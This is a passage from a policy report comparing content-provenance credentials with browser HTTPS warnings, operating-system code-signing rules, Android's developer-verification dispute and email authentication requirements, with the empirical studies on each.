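Finally, buyers must be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to respond. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, as the theory predicts, but many responders were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. *Mind The (Information) Gap* reports similar results from six experiments on consumers. People failed to distinguish information a marketer had deliberately left out from information missing by accident, and when they did notice a deliberate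 omission, they tended to interpret it generously.

Platforms are better placed than ordinary viewers to be suspicious of unsigned content. A platform sees millions of uploads, learns later that some were fake, and can measure how often those were unsigned. If unravelling happens with credentials, it will probably come from platforms and their ranking systems, while viewers still pay little attention to missing ones.

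### How people read an item without a label

Experiments on viewers began with warnings on false news. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans in 2017. For one group, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had recently introduced. The tag modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried it. They averaged 0.187 on a scale of perceived accuracy from 0 to 1, against 0.220 for false headlines in a group that saw no tags. But the group that saw tags gave untagged headlines higher ratings than the other group did, 0.229 for false ones and 0.542 for true ones, up from 0.220 and 0.530. When the researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that somebody had checked and verified them.

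The effect is small, and the researchers' model shows that it is a reasonable inference. Someone who knows that fact-checkers tag some false headlines should believe an untagged one slightly more, because it may have passed a check.

Their second experiment, with 1,568 people who share political content, is more relevant to credentials. When the researchers stamped only false headlines, participants said they would share 36.2% of the false headlines left unstamped, compared with 29.8% when there were no stamps at all. In another group, where most false headlines were stamped "FALSE" and most true ones "TRUE", the odds that someone would share an unstamped headline were about a fifth lower than with no stamps. People are mildly reassured when a headline has no warning, but they become slightly wary of unstamped headlines when true ones are usually endorsed. A feed that labels only AI images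 resembles the first case, and one that also shows which pictures came from a camera resembles the second.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), a team that included staff from Adobe and the BBC, tested C2PA-style records. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed with nine images and videos, first without provenance information and then with it. For about half the participants, some records were "incomplete", meaning that somebody had edited the file in a program that didn't update the record, or "invalid", meaning that somebody had tampered with it. For posts whose pictures showed what the claim said, a normal record raised trust by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, while an incomplete record lowered it by 0.53 and an invalid one by 1.14.

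Participants held faults in the provenance records against honest pictures. The evidence is narrow because the result for incomplete records on honest posts rests on a single news article. Feng and colleagues also put an indicator on every picture in the second feed, so they did not test a picture without a credential next to one with a credential.

More recent experiments have focused on AI labels. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan recruited 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 and showed each twelve posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs. Two of the three groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI images. The labels reduced belief that the event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. For unlabelled images, belief rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations.

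A participant who knew the design would have been right to trust unlabelled images more, because half of all the posts used AI but only three of the nine without a label did. Real photographs gained 0.024, while the 0.011 gain for unlabelled AI images was too small to distinguish from chance. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels on AI images also made people less willing to believe and share the accompanying posts, even when the claims were true.

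In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 participants from the EU and the United States to judge news posts that combined AI or human-made images with true or false claims. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. But participants who saw labels did worse on true claims with AI images and on false claims with human-made photographs. Overall, labels slightly reduced their ability to tell true claims from false ones. A third group saw some wrong labels and still relied on labels.

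A real photograph with a false caption has no AI mark, and viewers treated the lack of one as a point in its favour. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes labels will teach viewers to judge unsigned content well.

People can also become suspicious of genuine material. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by a person or by AI. The AI description lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought even the real photograph was synthetic. Those who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to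 want the outlet's newsletter and rated its quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was genuine. Publishers therefore have a commercial reason to sign their content even if no platform requires it.

These studies don't test a feed in which some real photographs display a credential and others don't, which is the case that matters most for a gate. Young and colleagues list it among the questions that still need research. The experiment with "TRUE" stamps suggests that viewers would rate the photographs without a credential slightly lower.

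### How browsers came to warn about unencrypted sites

Web browsers used to mark pages that had a security feature, and now they warn about pages that lack it. The feature is HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. For about two decades, browsers displayed a padlock on encrypted pages and nothing on the others, so an unencrypted page looked normal. Google made a first move in 2014, when it gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in search results.

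The table lists the main steps alongside the share of page loads that used encryption. The figures up to 2020 are approximate readings from Firefox, and the later ones come from Chrome, whose figures tend to be higher.

| Date | What changed | Encrypted page loads |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public; browsers still only praise encrypted pages | about 40% |
| January 2017 | Chrome and Firefox warn about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords | about 50% |
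| July 2018 | Chrome labels every unencrypted page "Not secure" | a little over 70% |
| February 2020 | Let's Encrypt issues its billionth certificate | 81% |
| September 2023 | Chrome replaces the padlock with a neutral settings icon | over 90% |
| October 2026 | Date Google set for Chrome to ask users before it opens an unencrypted public site | 95% to 99% |

In September 2018, two months after Chrome began to label all unencrypted pages, Google removed the green colour and the word "Secure" from encrypted ones. Google reasoned that users should be able to assume a site is safe unless the browser warns them. The padlock had never worked well as a label, and Google reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study correctly understood what it meant.

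Browser warnings about unencrypted pages followed the adoption of encryption and then sped it up. Chrome began with the pages where an unencrypted connection was most dangerous, and in October 2017 extended the warning to any unencrypted page where a user typed something. Each step annoyed fewer people than it would have a year earlier, because fewer unencrypted sites remained. A platform could phase in warnings about missing credentials the same way, starting with footage of wars and elections.

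Free certificates made the warnings tolerable. Site owners used to pay for a certificate, often tens of dollars a year or more, and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority supported by Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave certificates away and automated the procedure. Its software checks that the applicant controls the web address and issues the certificate within seconds. It served 46 million sites in June 2017 and 192 million in February 2020. Free encryption from the hosting company Cloudflare and pressure from browsers also contributed to the rise, but without Let's Encrypt, owners of small sites would have had to pay to remove the warning.

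Content Credentials have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt yet. SSL.com's free certificate is open only to products that have passed C2PA's evaluation, whereas Let's Encrypt requires no evaluation, registered company or name. A website can switch to encryption at any time and its old pages are covered too, but nobody can add a camera's signature to a photograph taken in 2015.

The warnings also rest on different evidence. Chrome's "not secure" label on an unencrypted connection is based on a fact about that connection, because someone on the same network can read or alter the page. A warning about an unsigned photograph would be a guess based on other people's photographs, and the formula gives roughly how often it would be right.

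Encryption also shows how quickly deceivers adopt a credential once it becomes free. PhishLabs, a security company that tracks password-stealing sites, found in late 2018 that about half of them used HTTPS. Two years later the share was above 80%, and a missing certificate was a poor way to spot a fraudster. Browsers still warned about missing certificates because encryption protects the connection no matter who runs the site, a benefit that a signature on a photograph does not provide.

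## How unsigned software came to be blocked

Browsers warn about unencrypted pages but still open them. Operating systems began with similar warnings about unsigned programs, and over thirty years they have made many of those programs hard to run and some impossible. Code signing uses the same kinds of hashes, signatures and certificates as a Content Credential. The operating system checks the signature when somebody tries to install or open the program.

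### Windows

Microsoft introduced Authenticode, its signature format for programs, with Internet Explorer 3 in 1996. Developers mainly used it to sign ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could install on a visitor's computer. If a control was signed, the browser displayed the publisher's name and asked whether to install it. Signing was optional, and a signature identified the publisher but did not indicate the quality of the code.

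Microsoft first blocked the most dangerous kinds of unsigned code. Later versions of Internet Explorer blocked unsigned ActiveX controls from the internet by default, while ordinary unsigned programs still ran after one click. Microsoft then turned to drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as graphics cards. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the system, where malicious drivers can hide from antivirus software. Windows XP warned about drivers that had not passed Microsoft's tests but let users click "Continue Anyway". The 64-bit version of Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, refused to load unsigned kernel drivers.

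Vista accepted kernel driver signatures backed by several certificate authorities. Since 2016, nine years after signing became compulsory, Windows 10 has required new kernel drivers to be signed by Microsoft itself, with exceptions for older drivers and some older computers.

For ordinary programs, Microsoft instead built SmartScreen into Windows 8 in 2012. It warns about downloaded programs that few people have used. A signature helps, because a program can inherit the reputation of its certificate, but a new developer's signed program can still trigger the warning. Until 2024, developers could avoid the warning by buying a more expensive certificate with stricter identity checks. Microsoft reported in 2011 that a program that triggered an early version of the warning had a 25% to 70% chance of being malware. Microsoft could measure this chance, unlike the equivalent chance that an unsigned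 upload is deceptive.

Smart App Control, a feature of Windows 11 since 2022, comes closer to requiring signatures. It allows a program that Microsoft's cloud service predicts to be safe. If the service cannot make a prediction, the program needs a valid signature from a recognized authority to run. The feature runs only on some computers, mainly those with a fresh installation of Windows. In February 2026 Microsoft announced that Windows would move towards running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default, and that users and administrators could still exempt particular apps.

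### Apple

Since Apple opened the App Store in July 2008, an ordinary iPhone has run only programs whose signatures lead back to Apple. Apple blocked other programs from the start instead of first warning users about them. Owners can sign an app for their own phone from a computer, but with a free account the app stops working after seven days. Because of legislation, Apple has allowed competing app stores in the European Union since March 2024 and in Japan since December 2025, but it still checks and signs the apps they distribute.

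The Mac had always run any program, but Apple gradually restricted which programs it would run. Gatekeeper, introduced in 2012, by default accepted downloaded programs only from the Mac App Store or from developers with an Apple certificate, which comes with a $99-a-year membership. In 2016 Apple took the option to allow programs from any source off the settings screen. From February 2020 it also enforced notarization, which requires developers to send each program to Apple for an automated malware scan before distributing it. In 2024 Apple removed the shortcut most people had used to open programs that failed these checks.

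The table shows what a user sees and how many actions an override takes. Each click, menu choice or password counts as one action, and the higher counts are approximate.

| Step | What the user sees | Actions to run the program anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP update, 2004 | A warning that Windows cannot verify the publisher | One |
| 64-bit Windows Vista, 2007 | The unsigned driver does not load | A restart and a choice in the startup menu, which lasts until the next restart |
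| iPhone, 2008 | No option to install | None available on the phone |
| SmartScreen, 2012 | "Windows protected your PC" | Two: "More info", then "Run anyway" |
| Gatekeeper, 2012 | A notice that the developer is unidentified | Three: Control-click, "Open", confirm |
| Smart App Control, 2022 | A notice that Windows blocked the program | None for a single program; about five to turn off the whole feature |
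| macOS Sequoia, 2024 | A notice that Apple could not check the program for malware | About six, in the system settings, including a password |

Apple never removed every override on the Mac, and people with technical knowledge can still clear the download marker with a typed command. But most people will not find an override that takes six actions in a settings screen when the warning contains no hint of it.

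### Android required signatures but not names

Android has required a signature on every app from the start, but it lets developers issue their own certificates. In C2PA's terms, such a signature is valid but not trusted. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, note that the vast majority of Android apps contain a single self-signed certificate. The signature mainly protects updates. A phone accepts a new version of an app only if it was signed with the same key as the old one, so the signature links an app to its earlier versions without revealing who made it.

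People could also install apps from outside Google's store, which is called sideloading. Since 2017, users have had to give the browser or other installing app permission once, then confirm each installation.

On 25 August 2025 Google announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) that every app on a certified device would have to come from a developer who had verified their identity with Google and registered the app. Frey, a Google vice president, compared the rule to the ID check at an airport, which is separate from the search of the bags, because Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app. Certified devices are those that ship with Google's services. They make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China by F-Droid's count, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification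 in Four Countries* (2026).

The rule was to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, which Google described as particularly affected by fraudulent apps. Brazil's banking federation and the Indonesian and Thai digital ministries welcomed it. Google's guide from that month told developers that users who tried to install an unverified app would see a message that Android had blocked it, and at first there was little sign that users could override the block. Soon afterwards Google confirmed an exception for the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developers' tool that normally installs apps from a connected computer.

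### What developers have to supply

Google's *Android developer verification* describes the process for developers who distribute apps only outside Google Play. They open an account, prove their identity, and register each app's package name, its unique identifier. To prove an app is theirs, they submit a copy signed with its private key.

To register with Google, an individual developer needs a government identity document and pays $25. An organisation needs a website that Google can verify and a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier that is free but can take 28 days to arrive, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. Developers who have lost their signing key cannot register their existing apps. Developers in countries under comprehensive sanctions cannot register because the law forbids Google to do business with them. Google does not run the check on phones inside those countries,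 so their apps would install normally there but count as unregistered elsewhere.

Students and hobbyists can open a free limited account with only an email address. Each recipient has to accept an invitation. The accounts were originally limited to 20 devices, but Google later raised the limit to 50, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is enough for a school project but not for a neighbourhood association with 200 members.

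### The objections of F-Droid and others

The sharpest opposition came from F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source Android apps. It inspects an app's published source code and usually builds and signs the app itself. Users rely on the inspection and the public code, and don't need to know the developer's legal name.

F-Droid explained in a September 2025 post why the new rule did not fit this arrangement. It cannot make volunteers register with Google, and if it registered their package names itself, it would in effect take exclusive distribution rights over other people's work. F-Droid predicted that the rule would end the project and similar stores "as we know them today". It also argued that Google could already deal with malware through Play Protect, the scanner on certified phones, which disables known malicious apps wherever they came from.

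More than 37 organisations, including the Free Software Foundation and the free-expression group Article 19, signed an open letter along similar lines in 2026, according to the European Pirate Party (2026). The party also says the programme breaches the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* reports that the letter lists other protections that do not require central registration, such as Android's permission system and its isolation of apps from one another.

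The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the power that the rule creates. It argued that such a system would tempt authorities to use it to block apps and to demand access to its database of developers. EFF was writing after Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration agents, at least partly because of threats from the US government. It also noted that Google announced the programme while fighting a court order to stop penalising developers who use competing stores.

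In reply to F-Droid's security argument, Google said that scanning catches many malicious apps but scammers replace them with new anonymous ones, and that an identity check would make each replacement harder. This is the main point of disagreement, and it depends on how easily a scammer can obtain another identity. Nolen Johnson of LineageOS, a modified version of Android without Google's services, took a position between the two sides. *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes him as writing that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers may be "a convenient side effect" of solving it this way.

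### The bypass

Google (2025) responded to early criticism in September 2025 by promising that sideloading was "not going away", although it then meant sideloading apps from verified developers. In November it announced that experienced users would also be able to install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow", which launched in August 2026.

To allow unregistered apps, the user first turns on Android's developer options by tapping the phone's build number seven times, then finds the setting for unverified developers. After confirming that nobody is pressuring them and entering a PIN, the user restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. The user then returns to the setting, authenticates again, and allows unregistered apps either for seven days or indefinitely. Android still shows a warning with an "Install anyway" button for each unregistered app.

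Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, counts six steps. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, counts nine because it lists menus and warnings separately. The wait matters more than the number of steps. Google designed the process to protect people when a scammer is coaching them over the phone. The restart cuts off a call or remote connection, and the delay removes the urgency. An experienced user has to wait one day, once per phone.

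Users can install apps through ADB without waiting. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s new Android sideloading rules are live*, also describes Shizuku, an app that uses the same route without a computer. People who switch to LineageOS or GrapheneOS, both modified versions of Android, avoid the check entirely.

These options do not satisfy the critics. Keep Android Open calls the advanced flow a trap door, because Google delivers it through its own services and could lengthen or remove it without releasing a new version of Android. Apple did remove the Mac shortcut, but only after twelve years. In an *Android Authority* poll, 82% of respondents called the new flow overkill or said it made Android less open, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. The respondents were Android enthusiasts who chose to answer, so the poll reflects opinion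 among the people most likely to sideload.

### What had taken effect by December 2026

In August 2025, Google planned for the first stage to cover any app installed on a certified device in the four countries. *Android developer verification* (2026), which Google published in June, limited that stage to apps installed from Google Play and the app stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. It began on 30 September 2026 on phones and tablets with Android 7 or later.

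According to Google's FAQ, the requirements do not yet apply to apps from other stores or direct downloads. But Siddiqui cites a Reddit user who described restrictions on apps from F-Droid and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Google may have applied the check more widely than it announced, or the user may have described the later stage. One user's report is weak evidence against the FAQ and the other press coverage, so it is more likely that only the seven stores were under the rule by December.

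On 19 November Google announced that the worldwide rollout would start in January 2027 with the same seven distributors and extend to every source over several months. F-Droid was still operating in September 2026 and was preparing version 2.0 of its app (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). Its prediction has therefore not yet been tested. When the rule reaches F-Droid, users who have not completed the advanced flow will be able to keep the unregistered apps they already have but will need ADB to update them. People who do nothing will gradually be left with outdated apps, which is itself a security risk.

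### How much malware comes from outside the store

Google bases its case on a comparison between apps from its own store and sideloaded apps. Frey reported over 50 times as much malware from internet-sideloaded sources as on Google Play. Seven months later, Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, raised the figure to over 90 times. Neither explains how the malware was counted. The ratio could compare numbers of malicious apps, numbers of installations or rates of infection, which can differ greatly.

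| Source and period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Devices affected by a potentially harmful app | 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play; eight times as often on devices with apps from elsewhere |
| Kotzias and colleagues, June to September 2019 | Unwanted apps as a share of all installations from each source | 0.6% from Google Play, 3.2% from other app stores, 3.8% from web downloads |
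| Google, 2024 review | Installations from major malware families linked to financial fraud | Over 95% came through browsers, messaging apps or file managers |
| Google, 2025 | New malicious apps from outside Google Play that its real-time scanner found | Over 27 million |

Apps from outside the store are about five to eight times as dangerous as those inside it by the two measures of risk to users, far below 50 or 90 times. Those measures are older, and Kotzias and colleagues count adware as well as malware, which probably narrows the gap. A count of malicious apps can be much higher because scammers can generate a slightly altered app for each campaign, so the 27 million figure is weak evidence of how many people lost money.

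Kotzias and colleagues used records from 12 million devices belonging to customers of one security company, with relatively few in Indonesia. Google Play had the lowest rate of unwanted installations but delivered 67% of them, because it delivered 87% of all installations. So in 2019, a rule that eliminated every unwanted app from outside the store would have left two-thirds of unwanted installations in place.

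Google's 2024 figure is the strongest support for its policy because it concerns the fraud that the rule is meant to reduce. It also shows that the first stage can have achieved little, because the main channels for that fraud were browsers, messaging apps and file managers, which the rule did not cover in December 2026.

Google's scanner can check apps without identifying their developers. After real-time scanning began in India, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil, it found 515,000 new malicious apps and led to 3.1 million warnings or blocks, according to Google (2024). Frey writes that identity checks on Google Play since 2023 have helped to stop fraud, but gives no numbers. The benefit of verifying developers who distribute apps outside the store has not been measured.

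### Malware with a valid signature

Windows has the longest record of how criminals respond when signatures become valuable. In 2015 Kotzias, Caballero and two other researchers examined more than 350,000 suspicious Windows files. Most of the signed files were adware and similar programs rather than outright malware. Certificate authorities had revoked only about one in six of the certificates involved.

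Two years later Doowon Kim and colleagues at the University of Maryland found 189 malware samples with valid signatures, made with 111 certificates. Thieves had stolen the signing keys for most of the certificates, and criminals had obtained others by posing as real companies. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers. By 2018 the security company Recorded Future had found fraudulently obtained certificates for sale from $299, or about $1,600 for the kind that avoided SmartScreen warnings.

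These studies count the signed malware that researchers caught, so they don't measure the share that goes unnoticed, but they do show that criminals can buy an identity. Certificate authorities have required hardware storage for new keys since June 2023, which makes keys harder to steal but doesn't prevent impersonation. In October 2025 Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates that one criminal group had used to sign malicious files, including fake installers for Microsoft Teams. The group had used the signing services of Microsoft, DigiCert, GlobalSign and SSL.com. DigiCert and SSL.com also issue certificates for Content Credentials.

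Central approval has failed too. In 2021 researchers discovered that Microsoft had signed a malicious driver, later known as Netfilter, through its official programme. In 2020 Apple notarized copies of Shlayer, then the most common Mac malware. Apple revoked them, but the attackers soon got new versions notarized. Criminals also install honest companies' signed drivers that have known flaws, then use the flaws to enter the kernel. The signatures on these drivers are genuine, just as a signing camera would put a genuine signature on a photograph of a fake image on a screen.

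Careless handling of signing keys is common on Android. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, searched public code on GitHub every month from April 2023 to August 2024. They found 56,510 files containing signing keys, and for 5,673 of them the password was in the same project. They compared these keys with the signatures on more than 4,000 apps. Twenty-six certificates matched 278 real apps, 252 of them preinstalled on phones from seven manufacturers. The researchers signed a forged app with a recovered key, and their test phone accepted the forgery as a replacement for the real app.

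Meng and colleagues counted only keys that developers had accidentally published together with their passwords, so the total number of exposed keys must be higher. Registration would not stop an attacker who has such a key, because the forged app would appear to come from the registered developer and would lead investigators to the wrong person.

Signatures still let Apple or Microsoft revoke a certificate and block everything signed with it, including programs that no scanner has examined. Revocation is more useful the sooner it happens, but a 2018 study by Kim and colleagues found that certificate authorities took more than five months on average to revoke a compromised certificate after its abuse came to light.

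### Code signing and the five questions

The five questions about any requirement also have fairly clear answers for code signing. The company that makes the operating system does the checking, and most people cannot avoid its checks without changing devices. Apple and Google also run the dominant stores for their systems, so each gains when apps from elsewhere become harder to install.

Compliance was nearly complete before Android's rule took effect. By November 2026, registered apps made up over 99% of Android installations worldwide, partly because Google had automatically registered eligible Play developers' apps. The figure counts installations, so one popular messaging app weighs more than thousands of small ones, and the remainder could include many developers.

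The fee is $25 on Android and $99 a year for Mac developers, while a Windows certificate from a commercial authority often costs hundreds of dollars a year. For volunteers and anyone who works under a pseudonym, having to provide an identity document is a bigger obstacle than the fee.

An operating system may do anything from warning users about an unsigned or unregistered program to blocking it. The developer learns little from this because the installation fails on someone else's device. Android shows registration status in the developer's console, but a small developer on Windows may hear about a SmartScreen warning only from customers.

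Users can legitimately bypass the block on every system in the table except the iPhone, though the process has tended to get longer. Criminals bypass it with stolen keys and purchased identities, which a hobbyist is unlikely to use.

### Where the comparison with media fails

*Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that F-Droid has likened the rule to making writers and artists register with a central authority before they publish. The comparison holds for the burden on the person who has to register, but it is much weaker as an argument for doing the same to photographs.

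Once a malicious program runs, it can empty a bank account or lock a company's files, whatever the user believes. A photograph does harm by misleading people, who can doubt it, check it or read a correction. An image file can occasionally exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, but a credential would not prevent the attack, and the solution is to fix the program.

Malware is also easier to identify than deceptive photographs. A scanner can run a program in isolation and check whether it steals passwords. No similar test exists for photographs, because whether one is deceptive often depends on its caption. Microsoft could therefore measure how often its warnings were right, while a platform that warned about unsigned photographs would struggle to do so.

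A phone needs an app's signature to check that an update comes from whoever made the original app. This justifies compulsory signing of software even if nobody knows the developer's name, but the reason doesn't apply to photographs, which have no updates to protect.

The harm from wrongful refusal also differs. Someone who cannot install one weather app can usually find another, but a witness's video of a shooting may have no substitute. The phone's owner, who bears the risk of a bad app, can also choose to install it anyway. If a platform refuses a video at upload, the people who might have wanted to see it never learn that it exists, so they cannot make that choice.

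## How large mailbox providers came to refuse unauthenticated mail

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft refuse some mail whose origin they cannot confirm, although no law required them to. American telephone companies, by contrast, sign calls because Congress required it. When Gmail refuses a message, the sender gets an error notice, but the intended recipient usually never learns that the message existed, much as viewers usually never learn of a video that a platform turned away.

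### One newsletter and three checks

Email lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Suppose a museum that owns the domain museum.example sends a newsletter through a mailing company, and one subscriber uses Gmail. The newsletter has two sender addresses. The subscriber sees the one in the From line, while servers return undeliverable mail to a hidden one called the envelope address.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks which server delivered the message. The museum uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, to list the servers that may send its mail. Gmail looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting server is on it.

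DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds the same kind of digital signature that Content Credentials use. The mailing company's software signs the newsletter's text and parts such as the From line and subject, and Gmail checks the signature with the public key it fetches from the museum's DNS entry.

A fraudster could pass both checks with his own domain and still put the museum's address in the From line. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the From line, which engineers call alignment. Only one of the two checks needs to pass with a matching domain, and a subdomain such as news.museum.example normally counts as a match.

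The museum can also publish a DMARC policy for mail that fails. It can choose "none" to express no preference, "quarantine" to mark the mail as suspicious, or "reject" to ask receivers to refuse it. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, leaves the final decision to the receiver, so Gmail may deliver a message that failed or refuse one that passed. A pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized its use, and the message may still be unsafe or unwanted. DMARC also does not address lookalike domains or false display names.

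The museum proves that it controls its domain by editing its DNS entry, so it doesn't need a certificate authority or a trust list. Anyone who registers a domain can do the same.

### Why forwarding and mailing lists fail the checks

Some of the museum's subscribers may have given an alumni address, which their old university forwards to Gmail. Gmail then receives the newsletter from the university's server, which is not on the museum's list of authorized servers, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature usually remains valid because plain forwarding doesn't alter the text.

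Mailing lists cause more trouble. If a curator at the museum posts to a discussion list, the list's software may add a footer or a subject tag, so the DKIM signature no longer matches. SPF may pass for the list's own domain, but that domain does not align with the curator's address, so the post fails DMARC even though everyone involved was honest.

If the author's domain has a "reject" policy, subscribers' mailbox providers may refuse a mailing list post that fails authentication. The list software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as dead and unsubscribe them. This became a widespread problem in 2014, when Yahoo and AOL published "reject" policies for their own users' addresses. List operators responded by replacing the author's address in the From line with the list's address or a modified one. Herr and Levine call these workarounds far from ideal but firmly established.

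The DMARC standard forbids receivers to refuse mail solely because the sender's domain publishes a "reject" policy. It also acknowledges that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that its advice is unlikely to change this.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes email standards, tried to fix this with the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), issued as an experiment in 2019. With ARC, the mailing list records the results of its checks when the curator's post arrives, and signs that record before forwarding the post. Gmail can then see from the record that the signature was valid before the list added its footer. The newspaper's editing program similarly checks the camera's record and signs the result.

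Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, explain why ARC did not work across the internet. A spammer can also sign a statement that a message passed its checks, so Gmail needs a way to tell which forwarders are trustworthy. That required a reputation system for thousands of forwarders, and nobody built one in ten years. Early adopters instead kept short lists of forwarders they trusted. ARC also didn't record what a forwarder had changed in a message.

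One proposal would retire ARC in favour of DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM that would sign each message's source and destination. According to Suped (2026), a DMARC company, ARC was still officially experimental in late November, and the working group's chair wanted to wait for DKIM2 before reconsidering.

### From advice to refusal

In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication on incoming mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo adopted similar ones. Gmail at first returned temporary errors for some of the mail that did not meet them, and from April 2024 it rejected a gradually growing share of that mail.

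Microsoft announced its own authentication requirements on 2 April 2025 for its consumer email services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail (Puneeth, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, 2025). It had planned to send failing mail to the junk folder, but changed the penalty to rejection before the rules took effect on 5 May. In November 2025 Google increased its enforcement without changing its requirements (Spam Resource, *Google warns*, 2025).

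Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection, and a DNS entry that links the server's IP address to its name. Senders should also keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and send from an address whose domain matches the one that SPF or DKIM authenticates. Their marketing mail must also include a one-click unsubscribe link.

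Google counts as a bulk sender anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, adding up all subdomains. A sender who reaches that number once keeps the status permanently. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* gives these penalties:

| What is wrong with a bulk sender's mail | Penalty at Gmail |
|---|---|
| SPF or DKIM fails, or the From line does not align | Temporary or permanent refusal, or the spam folder |
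| No encrypted connection, or no valid DNS entry for the server | Temporary or permanent refusal, or the spam folder |
| No DMARC record | No help from Google with delivery problems |
| Marketing mail without one-click unsubscribing | No help from Google with delivery problems |
| Spam reports above 0.3% | No help from Google, and worse delivery |

The sending server can try again later after a temporary refusal, but a permanent refusal returns the message. The error code identifies the failed check. Google's table is milder on missing DMARC records than the rest of the same FAQ, which lists a temporary error for them. A record with the policy "none", which asks receivers to take no action, is enough, so a museum can satisfy this part of the rule with one line of text.

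Microsoft's threshold is also 5,000 messages with the same domain in the From line. Its support article *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* requires both SPF and DKIM to pass and at least one to align, and states that mail falling short is rejected. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step, but the support article matches the updated announcement and is probably the better guide. Yahoo sets no number. According to Mailgun, an email delivery company, Yahoo's product director, Marcel Becker, advised any organisation that regularly sends mass mail to consider itself a bulk sender.

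The rules cover only mail to consumer accounts. In a reply under its announcement, Microsoft said it had left out business customers for now because their complex mail flows can break DMARC. It aims to make authentication stricter over time. Google says it will likely require both SPF and DKIM to align eventually.

### How a few receivers set the rule for everyone

No law required mailbox providers to refuse unauthenticated mail. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 forbids false sender information in commercial email but does not require SPF, DKIM or DMARC. Google and Microsoft present the requirements as conditions for using their services.

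Large mailbox providers could impose authentication requirements because senders don't choose their recipients' providers. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users when *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) described it as the world's largest email provider. A museum that ignored Gmail's rules could no longer email its subscribers there. It also couldn't comply for Gmail alone, because its DNS records are public and apply to all its mail. Senders who had met Gmail's rules had therefore already done most of the work when Microsoft imposed similar ones 15 months later.

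The standards were already open, so any mail server could implement them without permission. That made the rule easier to accept than a proprietary scheme would have been, but it did not give small senders a say in when the standards became compulsory.

### What the requirements changed

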